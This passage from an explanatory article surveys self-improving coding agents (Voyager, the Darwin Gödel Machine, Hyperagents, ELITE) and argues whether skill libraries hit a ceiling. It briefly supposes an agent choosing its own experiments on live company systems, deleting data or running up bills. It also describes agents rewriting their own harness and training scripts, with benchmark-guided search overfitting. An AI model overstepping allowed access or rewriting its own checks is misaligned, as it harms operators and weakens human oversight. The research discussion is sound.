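4. Another instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. If it did, the program enters the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs, and it was the only agent to make a diamond tool, which it did in one run.

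When Wang and colleagues removed the library, the number of new items tended to level off late in the run, and the agent made no diamond tool in three runs. The library made little difference to early tools such as stone tools, which took an average of 11 rounds with it and 9 without. It helped more when the researchers put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. The agent completed each task in an average of 18 to 21 rounds with the library and 26 to 36 without it, and one attempt without it failed.

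Choosing suitable tasks mattered even more. With a random list of tasks, the agent found 93% fewer items, because some tasks were too hard when attempted out of order. Removing the self-check cut the number by 73%. The agent also found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. Voyager therefore needed more than a growing library to keep making discoveries.

An agent with end-of-session review can have a skill library, feedback and a check on each edit, but unlike Voyager, it doesn't choose its own tasks. It learns only from what users request. If nobody asks the web project's agent to restore a backup, its reviews won't reveal that the backup procedure is broken. An agent that chose its own tasks could try restoring one in a test environment. A failed experiment does no harm in Minecraft, but on a company's live systems it could delete data or run up a large bill.

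Voyager's growth also had limits. Minecraft has a finite number of items, and the experiment ran for only 160 rounds. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that agents such as Voyager do not rewrite the mechanism they use to improve.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets a coding agent rewrite its own harness, including its tools and the way it organises its work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests on coding tasks. One round has four steps:

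1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. The agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

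The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *α* is its score and *n* is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent with a score of 50% and four such offspring has a weight of 0.10. One with a score of 30% and none has a weight of 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose it. Weak agents thus get a chance to lead somewhere useful.

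Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds each on the benchmarks SWE-bench, which contains real issues from Python projects, and Polyglot, which contains programming exercises in several languages. They also tested versions of the method with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
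| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the score rose by 19 points when the starting agent made every edit and by 30 when the improved agents did the editing. The recursive part therefore added 11 points on SWE-bench, and it added 10 on Polyglot. Three runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, much smaller than either gain. These scores come from the benchmark subsets used to guide the search. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

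One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents learned to view part of a file and to replace a few words in it, whereas the starting agent could only display or overwrite whole files. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

The model stayed fixed throughout, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its abilities limit the system. On Polyglot, switching models raised the score more than improving the agent's code did. The improved agent scored 30.7% with o3-mini, the model used for the tasks in the original run, while the starting agent scored 35.6% when the researchers switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The improved code then added only 1.2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But on SWE-bench it raised the same model's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, so a better harness can sometimes make a large difference even to a different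 model.

### Newer self-rewriting agents

Researchers have since improved how such systems search for better code. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well all its descendants perform, because the best coder may not produce the best successors. The same paper reports that SICA, developed around the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench problems over 15 rounds of editing its own code.

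*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its behaviour on several tasks before editing itself, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. With the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, changes to the harness alone raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%, so large gains are evidently possible without changing the model's weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 78.3% for the system on 60 SWE-bench tasks.

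In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, however, improvement eventually stops. The model represents an agent's code as *L* design choices, of which *d* are wrong. If a task depends on *k* of them, the agent's chance of solving it is ((*L* − *d*)/*L*)*ᵏ*. With 100 choices and five per task, reducing the number of wrong choices from 20 to 10 raises the success rate from 33% to 59%. Correcting the rest raises it to 100%, and the agent then has the best possible program. The researchers use this model to compare ways of searching, so it does not show that real agents have such a limit, but it illustrates how an agent can successfully rewrite itself many times without its ability growing indefinitely.

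The system in *Hyperagents* can also edit the procedure that proposes changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed. Its score for predicting whether conferences would accept new research papers rose from 0% to 71.0%, though part of this gain came from learning to answer in the required format. Its score for designing robot rewards rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the original procedure made every edit, the scores were 0% and 0.213. The learned procedure also helped in a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems, where the original made little or no progress. This transfer is stronger evidence of a better editing procedure than a higher coding score alone. But in both original fields, a version that people had customised did about as well, and Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

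The newest comparison, from November 17, 2026, is in Ren, Rong and colleagues' *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. They introduced ELITE, which makes seven separate changes to the same agent and then has the model combine the compatible ones. ELITE never tests the new agents on benchmark tasks while improving them. Simple programs check only that the code runs and meets basic requirements. They compared ELITE with the two older systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model.

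| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 |

The two older systems used their scores on the Pro tasks to guide the search. They gained more than 26 points on those tasks and almost nothing on the other benchmarks, so much of what they learned was probably specific to the Pro tasks. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, their gains on the other benchmarks ranged from 0 to 8 points.

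ELITE succeeded without task scores, while models that rewrote expert skills without feedback damaged them. These results are compatible because ELITE adds working features to a program instead of rewording an expert's text, and its checks catch code that does not run. Without those checks, the Pro score was 59.4%, slightly lower than at the start.

In one ELITE run with DeepSeek, the first accepted update raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more updates brought it to 86.7%, a gain of only three tasks. A run with Claude Opus 5.5 and a different starting agent improved more gradually, from 71.7% at the start to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. Neither run is long enough to show whether the gains would have stopped.

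### The ceiling argument

There is a simple argument that an agent which edits its skills will eventually level off:

1. The model's weights stay fixed.
2. A skill helps mainly by adding something the model lacks.
3. Recurring work reveals only a limited stock of such things.
4. Each added skill has a cost.

If all four hold, new skills become less and less useful until they are no longer worth adding. Suppose a project has 40 facts that the model lacks, each with a 2% chance of coming up in any session, and the review records every one correctly. On average, the library will contain about 25 of them after 50 sessions, 35 after 100, and 39 after 200.

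The best objection to the first premise is that developers can use what agents learn to train the next model. Li describes systems that distil skills into adapters, small sets of additional weights. Zhou and colleagues describe two methods, Agent-RLVR and SWE-RL, that update a model's weights using feedback from coding. If a company trained a model on records of many sessions in which agents checked their work properly, the new model might check its work properly without loading a skill. That could raise the ceiling, and the ceiling could keep rising if each new model produced records good enough to train a better one.

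But this gain would require training the model, which most users of a skill library cannot do. The company would also need permission to use transcripts that might contain private code. Facts like the location of the web tests would still belong in a skill, since they are specific to one project and can change. A person can also easily correct a line of text, whereas Li classifies skills stored in weights as impossible to inspect and impossible to edit without retraining.

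Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that data. They add that, without further training, new text in the model's context could in principle let it recombine ideas in an open-ended way, if something outside the model tested the results.

The experiments on rewriting and revision support the second premise, since most of the benefit came from content the model would not have written itself. But an agent can also improve by organising what it already knows. The Mendel Gödel Machine gained more than 40 points on Polyglot by changing only the harness, and Voyager wrote new programs that called older ones. A library of 50 skills contains 1,225 pairs. Most would be useless, but a few might let the agent do something that neither skill allows alone.

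Agents can also make tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which builds and changes its own tools while working on a software issue. Such a tool may give the agent information it could not get before. The second premise allows for this if "something the model lacks" includes procedures and tools as well as facts. But this broader reading makes the third premise harder to defend, because there are far more possible procedures than facts about one project.

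New skills can also make new kinds of work possible. Once the web project's agent can run the tests reliably, the team might ask it to move the whole site to a different database. The agent would then find facts and problems that it couldn't find by working on the login page. For example, in POET, a system that trains simulated agents on changing terrain, agents learned to cross difficult terrain by first mastering other terrains, whereas training directly on the difficult terrain failed.

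This is the strongest objection to the ceiling argument. Its main weakness is that someone has to supply the harder tasks, and the fixed model has to be capable of doing them. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET itself would level off once its agents could cross every terrain the system can generate. Software has no such obvious limit, but a team creates one by giving its agent the same kind of work every week, even if the project changes. For example, when the web tests move to a new folder, correcting the path only restores an ability the agent already had.

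Better search, merging and longer context windows can all reduce the burden of adding skills to a library. This matters because a rarely used skill can take up many tokens for each use. If a skill's 100-token description loads in every session but the agent needs the skill in only one session out of 1,000, the harness loads 100,000 tokens of description for each use. A system that retrieves descriptions only when they are relevant could avoid most of this. It would still have to find the right skill, and Li finds evidence that searching one undivided list can become less reliable as a library grows. Someone also has to keep every skill up to date.

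The ceiling argument is therefore strong for an agent that keeps the same model and does the same kinds of work. What people and agents now do with skills mostly fits this description. Developers on GitHub mainly make incremental changes to their skills, and in SkillLearnBench, accuracy rose and then fell when a model revised its skills without outside feedback. The argument is weaker for an agent that makes tools, chooses new tasks and helps train its successor. It also doesn't establish how high the ceiling is, which could be far above where the agent started.

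### AI that improves AI models

An agent could also work on the model itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model. They left this for future work because training takes a lot of computing power and would have made the system much more complex. If this worked, the first premise of the ceiling argument would no longer hold.

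That kind of progress would not measure skill editing. A company could train a much better model without using skills, and an agent with an excellent `run-tests` skill could still be unable to train a model.

### Curves that would tell the two apart

Researchers cannot distinguish refinement from open-ended growth by scoring an agent on a fixed set of tasks, because the score cannot exceed 100% in either case. It would be better to count the kinds of task that the agent can do but a frozen copy of the starting agent cannot, given the same model and number of attempts. Researchers would have to keep adding new tasks and plot this count over a long series of reviews.

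Short experiments would not be enough. The following invented curves all start at the same rate, with about two new kinds of task per review:

| Reviews | Levels off at 100 | Slows but never stops | Keeps the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| 50 | 63 | 55 | 100 |
| 100 | 86 | 80 | 200 |
| 200 | 98 | 110 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 186 | 2,000 |

After 100 reviews, it would be hard to tell whether growth will stop or only slow down, but after 1,000 the difference would be obvious. Voyager's experiment had 160 rounds of prompting, the Darwin Gödel Machine's had 80 rounds of editing, and ELITE's had ten, so none of them was long enough to show which will happen.

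If people keep giving the agent harder tasks, a rising curve partly reflects their choices, so researchers should report results separately for tasks the agent found itself. They should also plot results against total cost, because a curve that rises steadily with each review could flatten against cost if each review costs more than the last. If the developer changes the model, researchers should start a new curve, with a new frozen copy for comparison.

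Comparing an agent that edits its own editing procedure with one that keeps its original procedure would show the effect of recursion. If both kept gaining new abilities at the same rate, their growth would be open-ended, but recursion would not be contributing to it. If the first agent pulled steadily further ahead, recursion would be adding to its growth. If the first agent gained abilities faster initially but both then levelled off, recursion would only have brought it to its ceiling sooner.
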